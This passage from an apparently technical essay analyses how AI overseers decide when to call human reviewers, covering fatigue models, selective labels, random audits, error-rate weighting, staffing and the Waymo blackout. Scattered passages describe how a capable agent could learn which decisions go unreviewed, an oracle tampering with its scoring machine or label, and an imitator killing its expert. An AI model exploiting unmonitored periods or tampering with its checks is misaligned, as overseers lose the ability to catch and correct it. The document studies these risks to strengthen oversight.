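A call rule could allow for some of these changes if they follow a pattern. Mou and colleagues collect evidence that they do, including the study in which 197 radiologists were less accurate on healthy patients in the late morning than in the early morning. The original paper, *Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020), describes a more complicated pattern. The share of healthy patients correctly cleared had nearly recovered by the mid-afternoon, at 81.39%, but was low again in the late afternoon, at 73.95%. Time of day had no clear effect on how well radiologists found cancers. The radiologists were reading test sets in workshops, and a third of the cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening. The study also didn't follow each radiologist through a morning, so some of the difference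 between hours may reflect who was reading when.

Other studies disagree on the direction. The Radiological Society of North America's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports that the odds of recalling a woman rose with every hour of the day. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) also found that suspicion scores rose during the day across 35,004 readings, but by an average of only about 0.005 points an hour. By contrast, the English and Norwegian readers became less inclined to recall anyone within a single session. Very long shifts seem to cause errors. *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch, and whose reports contained major discrepancies in 2% of cases in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier.

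Mou and colleagues also found that nine of the people who labelled the small photographs in CIFAR-10H passed the attention checks but still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. People and settings vary so much that a single assumed pattern of fatigue would often be wrong.

#### Using the expert's recent record

The call rule in Mou and colleagues' paper learns the pattern from examples. It keeps the extra "defer" output of Mozannar and Sontag's method, but calculates it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. At each step the network receives the new case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. Her accuracy is known only on cases sent to her, so the network keeps using the last result until a new one arrives.

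A simpler version has no memory and trains a separate "defer" output for each position in the sequence. Mou and colleagues compared both versions with a fixed rule that ignores time. The simulated experts' accuracy followed the curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators over sequences of 50 images. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Annotator | Fixed rule | Separate output for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without the expert's results |
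|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Nearly all the gain comes from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Knowing her recent results as well adds at most 0.36 percentage points. They become more useful when she departs from her usual pattern, because nothing else reveals the change. When annotator 454's accuracy dropped temporarily by a further 15 points, knowing the recent results added 0.58 points.

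Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' real answers, 200 from each, and the recurrent network beat the fixed rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With so few answers, the last gain can't be distinguished from chance. This was the paper's only test with real answers, and the annotators had labelled the images without any system calling on them. On chest X-rays, the new rule raised the average AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate sick from healthy patients, from 0.792 to 0.836. In that test, the simulated radiologist's decline was deliberately steeper than in the underlying data, to make the methods easier to tell apart.

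Under this rule, the system stops calling the expert if she does badly, so it can't detect when she improves. Mou and colleagues suggest calling her occasionally to check. The rule also requires somebody to establish whether her answers were right. That may take a biopsy, or may never happen for a command she refused.

#### Counting calls

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model fatigue with a system, FALCON, that counts the calls an expert has answered in a session. They assume that her accuracy rises over the first few calls as she warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. One of their example curves, applied to a session of 100 cases, starts at 90%, peaks near 99% after five calls, and falls to 96% after 20 calls, 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

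Under this assumption, each call lowers the expert's accuracy on later ones. Suppose she has answered 20 calls, and the system will certainly need her for 40 more. On the current case, the model's confidence is 0.80 and she would be right with a probability of about 0.96, so the system would call her under the ordinary rule. That would add about 0.16 correct answers now. But it would also move each of the 40 later calls one place further along the curve. Together they would lose the difference between her accuracy at 20 calls and at 60, or about 0.23 correct answers. The extra call is therefore worth only as much as one at the end of the session, when her accuracy would be about 0.73, which is less than the model's 0.80.

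FALCON learns this trade-off through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision by either party. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that go to the human. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than existing methods at every level of coverage. It also did well with simulated experts whose fatigue patterns fell outside the usual range of its training.

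All the experts in these tests were simulated using the fatigue curves that FALCON was designed for, and they tired quickly. On one image set their accuracy fell towards 40% to 50%, most steeply after 50 to 100 calls. The English mammogram readers, by contrast, caught as large a share of cancers after 200 cases as at the start. The simulated experts also never recovered within a session, and their errors didn't depend on the image.

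FALCON doesn't need to check the expert's answers, but it cannot detect when she is ill, or fresher than the curve predicts. Mou and colleagues' rule can adjust to unexpected changes in her performance if results come back in time. Neither approach models how a long wait between calls affects a person. In FALCON the count does not change while the model works alone, so an expert who has heard nothing for six hours has the same predicted accuracy as one who answered a call a minute ago. An overseer with very high coverage would need a different curve, based on the time since the last call, and there is little evidence from which to draw one.

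### Answers meant to influence the system

The human might choose her answer for its effect on the system instead of trying to answer correctly. Cohen's imitator gives her a reason to, because one answer can make further calls less likely than another would. If she has no strong preference between the answers and wants to get on with her own work, she would do best to give the one that leads to fewer calls. Someone who wants a stricter overseer may refuse a borderline command that she would have allowed if the system weren't learning from her.

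This is conjecture, because none of the studies described above told people that their answers would train a system or change how often it called them. Some users of coding agents do add rules that stop permission requests, which shows that some people will act to reduce calls, but they do it openly through a setting. Treiman, Ho and Kool have tested people who knew that their choices would train an AI, which is relevant to the wish to teach, but the wish to be left alone needs a separate test. An experimenter could give two groups the same cases, tell only one of them that consistent answers lead to fewer calls, and see whether its answers become more consistent. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell from a person's answers whether she has made up her mind or wants the calls to stop.

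## What the human's reaction does to the training data

A learned overseer gets the human's answer to a case only if it calls her about it. Its training data therefore contain only the answers she gives when called, but it uses them to decide the cases on which it doesn't call her. If being called changes her answers, for any of the reasons in the previous section, the overseer learns the changed answers.

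### Called and not called

Let x be a case, including everything the system can see when it decides. For each possible answer a, there are two probabilities:

- P₁(a | x) is the chance that she answers a if the system calls her about x.
- P₀(a | x) is the chance that she would choose a if she met x in the ordinary course of her work, without a call.

The training data come from P₁. They also describe P₀ if two conditions hold. First, the call must not change the human's answers, so that P₁(a | x) = P₀(a | x) for every a. Second, nothing outside x may affect both her answer and the decision to call her. The second condition fails if, for example, a colleague sends her a command by hand after hearing a rumour about it that the learner can't see. It holds if the system bases the decision on x alone, perhaps with a random draw. A designer can ensure this through the call rule, but the first condition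 depends on the person who answers.

Whether a gap between P₁ and P₀ is an error depends on what the overseer is supposed to reproduce. If it should act as the human would if she did the whole job herself, the target is P₀. Christiano's counterfactual loop aims at what she would say if asked, so its target is P₁ for calls made at random. Her answers when the overseer calls because it is in doubt may not match that target. If a separate standard, such as a biopsy, determines the right answer, neither distribution is the target, although P₁ still determines how often a call produces that answer.

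Learning to defer can make the opposite mistake. It needs the expert's accuracy under P₁, because her answer counts only when the system calls her. But many of its training sets contain answers that people gave while labelling every case. Mou and colleagues train their recurrent network on sequences that include the expert's result at every step, then run it in a setting where it receives results only for the cases it hands over. In their simulations, the expert's accuracy depends on a case's position in the sequence, not on whether the system has been calling her, so they can't show what happens when the calls change her accuracy.

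### The assumption inside the Bayesian imitator

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed treats the two distributions as equal in the equation that sets its own behaviour. Each step of its history contains an action, the world's response and a flag q, which is 1 if the expert chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The equation is

P(q = 0, a) for the imitator = the lowest P(q = 1, a) among the kept hypotheses,

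where both sides depend on the history so far. The left side is the chance that the imitator takes action a itself. The right side comes from forecasts of what the expert does when she is the one choosing. The imitator thus applies what it has learned about called steps to steps without a call.

None of its hypotheses could do otherwise, because they all assign q = 0 a probability of zero. Cohen and colleagues do this for convenience, reasoning that a model of the expert may as well treat it as certain that she is choosing. Steps without a call can't favour one hypothesis over another, because all the hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the imitator's own actions and to the world's responses.

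This leaves some evidence about P₀ unused. Suppose the imitator blocks a command, and the expert notices an hour later and reverses the block. The reversal enters the history as an event in the world. A hypothesis can use it to predict the expert's next answer, but the hypothesis's weight doesn't change based on how well it predicted the reversal.

### Reactions that a hypothesis can describe

The history contains every past flag, so a hypothesis can make the expert's answers depend on the record of calls. It can describe someone who becomes stricter after a thousand steps without a call, or careless after fifty calls in a row. It can also describe someone who reacts to θ, the call probability, though a list restricted to fast programs might not contain such a hypothesis.

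No hypothesis can describe a reaction to something missing from the history. Suppose a manager emails the staff on Monday, warning that the overseer has been making mistakes, and the staff all become stricter. Unless the email is among the imitator's observations, the true description of the expert is not on the imitator's list of hypotheses, and realizability fails. Cohen and colleagues accept that there will always be some mismatch between a model and a real person. They think it plausible, but don't prove, that the imitator will keep a bad event unlikely if the event is unlikely under the closest hypothesis on its list.

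A reaction can take a long time to learn even when some hypothesis describes it correctly. A quiet period of 10,000 steps ends in one call, which provides one answer. Collecting sixty such answers would take 600,000 steps, and by then the person may have changed or left.

Data from calls alone can never reveal P₀. Suppose one person says "unsafe" 30% of the time whether or not the system calls her, and another says it 30% of the time when called and 10% otherwise. Both answer calls with the same probabilities, so a learner that has only those answers can't tell the two people apart, and the imitator doesn't even have separate hypotheses for them.

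Many of these reactions break the fairness condition, so the guarantee about unlikely events no longer holds. A reaction to the message "the system is unsure" also breaks the condition, because the message depends on θ, and θ depends on which earlier steps led to calls.

The proof compares what actually happens with a case in which the expert makes every decision, so that every flag is 1. If she ignores the flags, the imitator makes any action at most 1 + θ times as likely on each step, which is never more than twice. But she might let a dangerous command through 1% of the time when she makes every decision and 20% of the time when a call interrupts a long silence. On a step where the imitator is sure to call, the command would then be 20 times as likely to go through as if she made every decision, and the proof cannot limit that factor.

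### From 10% to 30%

A hypothetical example shows how the error passes through training. A person reviews commands that change who can read a folder. She judges 10% of them unsafe in her own work, but 30% of the same kind of command unsafe when the overseer calls her because it is unsure. The designer wants the overseer to act as the reviewer would in her own work.

Suppose the imitator has two hypotheses of equal weight, with rates of 10% and 30%, and α is 0.05. The lowest probability is 0.1 for "unsafe" and 0.7 for "safe", so θ is 0.2. Each "unsafe" answer triples the odds in favour of the 30% hypothesis, and each "safe" answer multiplies them by 7/9. After about 100 commands, the imitator has made around 20 calls and received perhaps six "unsafe" answers. The odds are then about 22 to 1, which leaves the 10% hypothesis with 4.4% of the weight. This is below the cut-off, so the imitator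 drops it.

| | Both hypotheses kept | Only the 30% hypothesis kept |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator blocks the command itself | 10% | 30% |
| Imitator approves the command itself | 70% | 70% |
| Imitator calls her | 20% | 0% |
| Commands blocked in total | 16% | 30% |

The total for the first column includes the 30% of calls that she answers with "unsafe". Of the next 1,000 commands, the imitator blocks about 300, while she would have blocked about 100. The imitator makes no more calls about these commands, so its posterior does not change. This is consistent with the theorem that the imitator's choices approach the expert's, because the theory defines the expert's policy as what she does when she is choosing.

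A rule based on costs would respond to the same answers by calling more. Suppose the system calls whenever its confidence is below the earlier threshold of 75%. A system that had learned the 10% rate would be 90% confident that such a command was safe, and would approve it. After learning the 30% rate, it is only 70% confident and calls every time. If a call costs 1 and a mistake costs 4, approving the command costs 0.4 on average by the standard of her own work, so each call wastes at least 0.6. These calls are also made in doubt, and she again answers "unsafe" to 30% of them. Retraining on the new answers therefore gives the system a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, 30%.

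The opposite reaction is more dangerous. Suppose she would judge 30% of the commands unsafe in her own work, but says so on only 10% of calls because she has fallen into the habit of approving. The cost rule now gives the system 90% confidence, so it stops calling and approves everything, including the 30% she would have refused. When her reaction made the system too cautious, it kept calling and somebody might have wondered why there were so many calls, but a drop in calls is likely to look like progress.

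### When the agent shapes the expert

In the comments on michaelcohen's forum post, Koen Holtman objected that the theory gives the expert a fixed policy, which doesn't make her behaviour independent of how the agent is built. The policy determines what she does after each possible history, but the agent's construction influences which histories occur. Holtman drew this from his example of the imitator that kills the expert and records her silence as her choice. He suggested that causal models would better describe an expert whose policy changes along with the agent's.

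The folder example raises the same problem without a death. The reviewer has a fixed policy of saying "unsafe" 30% of the time if the system calls her when in doubt, and 10% of the time otherwise. An overseer that calls only when in doubt will learn the 30% rate, while one that watches her do her own work will learn the 10% rate. The same policy produces different training data for each overseer, and the answers each one collects will confirm its predictions.

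Cohen replies that a low enough α keeps the true model under consideration. This addresses Holtman's example but not the general objection, because lowering α produces more calls, and so more answers from P₁, but none from P₀.

Cohen and colleagues partly anticipate the problem. Their results about the course of events require fairness, meaning that the world treats an action the same way regardless of who chose it. Without fairness, they argue, it is unclear what imitation achieves. Holtman's objection therefore shows how much the theorems depend on the fairness condition, but it doesn't refute them.

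The world may also not be fair. In the same thread, Kosoy pointed out that a user and an AI taking the same action are not physically identical events, and that an attack might exploit the difference. Even without an attack, an employee may accept a refusal from her supervisor but appeal the same refusal from software, so copying the supervisor's refusals exactly would still lead to different events.

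### Missing labels and moving targets

Statisticians call part of this problem selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail decisions as a leading example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the written record omits, so the defendants she released may be more reliable than those she jailed, even if their records look the same. An overseer has the same difficulty learning the consequences of its decisions, because once it blocks a command, no one can observe whether that command would have done harm.

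Calls add a difficulty that bail doesn't have, because the supervisor knows that the system has called her. Her response shows how she answers a call, which may not be what the designer wants to know. A court does want to know how defendants behave when released, so releasing some at random would give it outcomes that represent everyone's. Calling the supervisor at random likewise removes the bias in which cases reach her, but it gives an unbiased estimate only of P₁ for random calls and doesn't show how close that is to P₀.

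The training data also change when the system changes. A traffic forecast, for example, can send drivers onto other roads and so change the traffic it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining reaches such a model, as long as the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

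A stable model can still be wrong about P₀. Suppose each call shows the supervisor r, the system's current estimate of how often such commands are unsafe, and she then says "unsafe" at a rate of 10% + 0.5r. Without a call, her rate is 10%. If the system starts with an estimate of 40%, she says "unsafe" 30% of the time. Retraining lowers the estimate to 30%, which brings her rate down to 25%, and further rounds bring it to 22.5%, then about 21%, until it settles at 20%. The system's estimate then matches her rate, so comparing the two shows no error, even though she says "unsafe" twice as often as she does without a call.

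If she responded more strongly, at a rate of 0.10 + r, each round of retraining would raise the estimate by ten percentage points until she was calling every such command unsafe. A designer who saw the estimate climb would at least know that something was wrong. The system that settled at 20% gives no such warning, and somebody would have to change the way it calls on her to find its error.

### An experiment with two messages

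A designer can measure part of the gap by randomly choosing, for each suitable command, whether the supervisor reads "the system is unsure" or "routine check". The layout, the time limit and the information about the command stay the same. If how often she says "unsafe" differs between the two messages by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

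| "Unsafe" after "routine check" | "Unsafe" after "the system is unsure" | Answers needed per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 15% | 686 |

About 124 answers in all would therefore be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the folder example, but not to measure it well. If she said "unsafe" 19 times out of 62 after one message and 6 times out of 62 after the other, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 35 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of the estimate would take about 460 answers per message.

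These calculations treat the answers as independent, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. Each participant should therefore receive both messages equally often, and the analysis should compare her answers under one message with her answers under the other. She should never see the same command twice, since she might remember it. Instead, two people can judge the same command, one with each message.

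Both messages announce a call, so the experiment compares two kinds of P₁. Estimating P₀ requires a third condition, in which the supervisor does the whole job for a day and the overseer only records her decisions. This takes more of her time, and she may behave differently if she knows she is being recorded, but her decisions in this condition are the closest to what an imitator of her own work should copy.

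Including commands whose effects are already known also helps. Suppose 10 of every 100 commands are harmful. After "routine check" she refuses 10, including six harmful ones. After "the system is unsure" she refuses 30, including nine harmful ones. With the warning, she catches three more harmful commands but also refuses 17 more harmless ones. If missing a harmful command is more than about six times as bad as refusing a harmless one, her answers under the warning are better to train on, even though they differ from her usual practice.

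The messages should be true, because calling a doubtful case routine or announcing doubt that the system doesn't have would mislead the supervisor. One solution is to use only cases on which the system is in doubt, and to mention the doubt in only half of them. Bondi and colleagues did something similar with their animal photographs. Supervisors can agree in advance that some messages will leave out the system's doubt. But if they learn that chance decides which ones, they may start to ignore the messages, and the experiment will then underestimate the messages' effect in daily use.

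If the effect is large, the designer can store the message with each answer and give it to the model as an input. Cohen and colleagues' imitator could take it as part of the observation that comes before her answer. The overseer can then predict how she would answer a routine check, even if it makes most of its calls when it is uncertain. It needs some answers to routine checks for each class of case, because the effect may be 20 points for folder permissions and zero for deleted files.

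## Setting, staffing and checking a call rule

Consider an overseer that makes 100,000 decisions a day, around the clock. The designer has set its threshold by weighing the burden of a call against the harm from a mistake, and 2% of decisions fall below it, triggering 2,000 calls. The system also makes random calls on 1% of the other 98,000 decisions, adding 980. At three minutes each, the 2,980 calls take 149 hours. Someone who can concentrate on calls for six hours a day answers 120 of them, so the job needs about 25 people a day, or 35 on the payroll if each works five days in seven.

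A stricter threshold soon raises staffing costs. If 5% of decisions triggered a call, the job would need 50 people a day. A designer who can afford only 25 can rank decisions by the likely gain from a call and set the threshold so that only the top 2% trigger one.

### Staffing for the queue

Twenty-five people supply 150 hours a day, one hour more than the calls require. With those hours spread over the full day, six people are on duty for 18 hours and seven for the other six hours. About 124 calls arrive each hour and six people can answer 120, so the queue grows by about four calls an hour for most of the day. A little spare capacity makes a large difference, according to the standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and vary in length.

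| People on duty at all times | People needed each day | Average wait before someone takes the call |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | Keeps growing |
| 7 | 28 | 2.6 minutes |
| 8 | 32 | 41 seconds |

Answering triggered calls first costs less than hiring more reviewers. A triggered call holds up a decision, but the system can act on a random case without waiting for the answer, as in Christiano's counterfactual loop. If six reviewers follow this order, triggered calls wait about 1.6 minutes on average, even while random cases pile up. Reviewers can work through the backlog when seven are on duty.

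In practice, calls don't arrive at a steady rate. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social platforms, where software decides about most posts and people review the rest. The paper cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer answered 120 calls a day, 20 days a month, people would see 0.06% of the posts.

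Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which send reviewers too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that changes with the queue. It compares the expected loss if the system decides alone with the number of similar posts already waiting. Suppose one type of post has an expected loss of 0.1 an hour and people keep viewing each one for 50 hours. The total expected loss is 5, so if the rule gives the loss and the queue length equal weight, the system calls a reviewer when fewer than five similar posts are waiting and otherwise decides alone.

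Lykouris and Weng prove that the average loss, measured against a benchmark with the same staff, grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. If software decides everything, or people review everything, the loss can grow in proportion to that time. Their proof assumes that a reviewer always sees the truth, no matter how many posts she has already judged, so it leaves out fatigue.

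They also reserve one place in the queue for a post worth reviewing mainly as training data. They object to setting aside a fixed share of reviewers for this work because a fixed share can't adapt to changes in the flow of posts. Letting random cases wait for a quiet hour avoids much of this waste.

### Choosing cases by chance

Triggered calls reveal little about the decisions the system made with confidence. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains how random calls can provide that information. A model can fail in use because the cases it handles differ from those it trained on. People can address this by labelling a random subset of the new cases, chosen only after the model has decided. If the model can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't treat them differently, so its behaviour on them is good evidence about the rest. Christiano thought this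 was more than most systems need, and he doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographic random number generator to choose the cases.

Researchers who study oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, arrived at the same device for another reason. An oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle. Its answers are occasionally hidden from everybody at random, which they call an erasure. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

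In their experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased so that nobody saw it, a company made its basic profit. If the forecast was public, the company made 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a public forecast of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network trained only on erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on those but not on public forecasts, because it was predicting the profit a company would make if nobody saw the forecast.

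A network trained on public forecasts would have settled on 10.5 for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Its forecasts would have matched the outcomes, and nothing in the training data would have shown that they were inflated. The same problem arises with the supervisor whose answers moved with the system's estimate until both settled at 20%. The designer can address it by hiding the estimate from the supervisor on randomly chosen calls and training only on the answers to those calls.

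Wei Dai connected the two lines of work in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). Dai explained that an erasure just means the case was randomly selected for training, and stressed that whoever supplies the label can see the question but must not see the system's answer. A reviewer who sees that the overseer approved a command may lean towards approving it too, just as people leaned towards a model's prediction when Bondi and colleagues showed it to them.

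She also shouldn't consult another copy of the overseer. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure nobody should put the same question to a second oracle, because its answer could bring back the influence that the erasure removed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the operator gets no sample of labelled cases.

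A random draw can't make a system cooperate. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a capable oracle might tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Dai thought hiding the answers made this much less likely, but later acknowledged that an oracle might also try to change the label it has to match.

### Estimating the error rate

Suppose reviewers find that the overseer was wrong in three of the day's 980 random cases, or 0.31%. With so few errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The best estimate for the 98,000 confident decisions is about 300 errors, but the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 870. A week with 21 errors in 6,860 random cases gives the same rate with an interval of 0.19% to 0.47%. Combining days narrows the interval without extra calls, though it can hide a sudden change in the error rate.

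To estimate the error rate over all decisions, the operator has to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that the decision led to a call. A confident decision had a 1% chance of a random call, so each random case represents 100 decisions. A triggered call was certain, so each triggered case represents only itself. Suppose the overseer's preferred action was wrong in 400 of the 2,000 triggered cases.

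| | Calls | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 2,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Random | 980 | 3 | 100 | 300 |

On its own, the overseer would have made about 700 errors in 100,000 decisions, a rate of 0.7%. An operator who ignored the weights and divided 403 errors by 2,980 calls would get 13.5%, almost twenty times too high. Only about 300 of the 700 errors take effect, because reviewers settle the triggered cases.

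The same weighting works for a system whose call probability varies from case to case, such as the imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed. A case with a θ of 0.4 has a weight of 2.5, while one with a θ of 0.0001 has a weight of 10,000, so a single error in such a case could greatly change the whole estimate. No weight can make up for cases with a θ of zero. The designer can set a minimum θ of, say, 1%, which keeps every weight at or below 100. The system has to log θ when it makes each decision.

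The minimum can be higher where mistakes do more harm. If 8,000 of the confident decisions delete something, the system could make random calls on 5% of those and on about 0.64% of the other 90,000. The total is still 980 calls, but a wrong deletion is five times as likely to reach a reviewer. The weights become 20 for deletions and about 155 for everything else.

### Why rare disasters escape

If the overseer confidently makes one disastrous decision a day, and each has a 1% chance of triggering a random call, it takes 69 days before a reviewer is more likely than not to have seen one. Christiano makes a similar calculation in *Handling adversarial errors*. If a learner gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, it makes about 99 bad decisions before one is corrected.

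A day without errors in the sample proves little. If the overseer made 300 errors a day, the daily sample of 980 would still contain none about one day in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in 100,000 confident decisions, reviewers would need to find none in about 300,000 random cases. At 980 cases a day, that would take ten months, and the system would probably have changed by then.

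Christiano also describes a case in which one small error makes every answer that depends on it wrong. An AI says whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. A person checks the answer by asking the same question about each half of the range and comparing the results, then repeats this with one of the halves until a single number is left. If the AI is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its answer for the whole range is also wrong, but the check reaches 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concluded that something has to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it.

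Triggered calls to a human can work when the system has some sign of trouble, such as disagreement between its models. For irreversible actions, a designer can require a call every time.

Reviewers may also miss errors in the work they check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that AI outputs may be more correlated than people's work, so the same unnoticed mistake could recur in many places. If an overseer's errors follow this pattern, reviewing a random sample will underestimate the error rate, because reviewers will count only the errors they notice.

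### Inserted test cases

An operator can estimate how much reviewers miss by inserting cases with known answers. Suppose reviewers receive 20 harmful test commands in a day and refuse 12. They catch 60%, so the three errors in 980 suggest a true rate of 0.51%, not 0.31%. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%, so the operator should combine results from several days. The operator needs harmless test cases too, or a reviewer who refuses everything will get a perfect score. The system must also block every harmful test command, whatever the reviewer answers.

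Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used planted commands in this way and found a low catch rate that approval figures would not have shown. Test cases may also improve attention, as bursts of common targets did in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiments, though with more false alarms.

Whoever writes test cases draws on harms that people already recognise. If the errors left in the overseer after training are mainly ones that people don't notice, the catch rate on test cases will be higher than the real one.

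### Known shifts and unpredictable cases

Reviewers can prepare for calls they foresee, but an agent or overseer that foresees calls may behave differently when it expects none. Reviewers only need to know their hours, so a designer can give them a schedule and still draw the cases for review in a way the system cannot predict.

The reviewer can work a fixed shift and expect about 120 cases, while the random draw covers all hours. The overseer has already acted on the randomly drawn cases, so the morning shift can review those from the night. If the draw ran only in office hours, nobody would label confident decisions made at 3 a.m., and a capable agent could learn that they go unreviewed. Forecasting busy periods helps plan shifts without revealing which case comes next.

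Reviewers should get random and triggered cases in one queue. A team that handled only random cases would see about three errors in 980, and people miss the largest share of errors when errors are this rare. In the combined queue, the overseer's preferred action is wrong in 13.5% of cases. Using the same layout for both kinds of case also stops reviewers from treating the random ones as a formality. However, reviewers then can't tell when the system is uncertain, and knowing this may improve some answers. The two-message experiment can show whether it matters for a particular team.

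The evidence for this design is indirect. Luijkx and colleagues' results support combining random and triggered calls, and research on rare targets supports the single queue. The studies of attention didn't compare people who knew their hours with people who could receive a call at any moment, so an operator would have to make that comparison.

### While the system waits

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily paused its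 service in the area.

Stopping to ask caused problems. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that cars stalled in intersections, blocked main roads and, according to a city official, impeded emergency vehicles. Some cars blocked each other, and Stanford CIS notes that remote helpers who treat each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars have to move before others can. The power cut also took down cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and a car that loses its connection can't call anyone.

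Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He said Waymo couldn't handle so many requests for help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

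Christiano had raised this danger on a larger scale in the comments on michaelcohen's post, wondering whether all the aligned systems might block at the same moment. Whatever makes one system uncertain can easily make every copy of it uncertain too.

A server failure might cause the overseer with 100,000 decisions a day to make 2,000 extra calls in an hour. Six people would need more than two days to clear them, even if they ignored the random cases, because ordinary triggered calls take up most of their time. All 25 people working at once would need nearly five hours. A group of calls with one cause may need only one answer, so the system should be able to present them together.

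Waymo is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". This should reduce calls, but the cars will also act alone in conditions where they used to ask. The change is easier to justify if the company knows how often its people overruled the cars at dark traffic lights. Random calls from earlier, smaller power cuts could show how often people would have overruled the cars in cases where the cars would not have asked.

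#### When nobody answers

Humans can also be absent for long periods. Christiano considers this in *Synthesizing training data*, where people label cases each morning and the system works alone for the rest of the day. A second model estimates the probability that each new case could not have come from the training data. If that probability is above 99%, the system stops and warns the user. This could stop the system far too often. Any case with a visible calendar would set off the warning, because today's date never appears in yesterday's data.

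Christiano's remedy is a third model that generates plausible cases for the next day, including ones the system would probably get wrong, so that people can label them in advance. He described the scheme as "not very good" and offered it mainly to show that the problem isn't impossible. An operator can already use a simpler version by writing cases for a power cut, a cyberattack or a mass deletion and collecting people's answers before any such event happens.

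For each type of action, the designer should also decide what the system does if no answer arrives in time. A request to delete files can expire, leaving the files untouched. A coding agent can work on another part of the task. A car needs a place to pull over, because stopping where it is may be the most dangerous choice. The system must always record that nobody answered, so that it doesn't treat the silence as a decision and learn from it, as the imitator did in Holtman's example.

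### Can a call be less safe than acting?

In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Kosoy proposed a way to reduce the number of calls. The proposal assumes that replacing a safe action with a call can't make the system's behaviour unsafe, an assumption Kosoy said "can and should be questioned".

Suppose an overseer that acts alone has a 1% chance of an accident that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 1 unit. Calling a human always prevents the accident, but each minute of waiting does 0.2 units of harm. A call that takes four minutes in total does 0.8 units, so it is safer than acting alone. If a backlog makes the call take an hour, it does 12 units, twelve times the expected harm of acting alone. The call is worthwhile only if the answer comes in less than five minutes.

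The assumption is reasonable for a file server that can leave a folder alone until morning. It requires that nothing gets worse during the wait, that the human's answer is at least as good as the system's action, and that the call doesn't harm other decisions by delaying them or tiring the person who makes them. A call rule therefore needs estimates of the current waiting time and the chance that the human is right. Otherwise, an attacker who can raise a system's uncertainty might stop it, or bury an important call under thousands of trivial ones.

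### Measurements to keep

The operator can check most of this from a log with an entry for each decision, giving θ, the action, the reason for any call, the wording of the message, the answer and the time it took.

| Measurement | Sign of failure | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted error rate from random calls, by type of action | The upper end of the interval exceeds what the designer will tolerate | Call more often on that type, and retrain |
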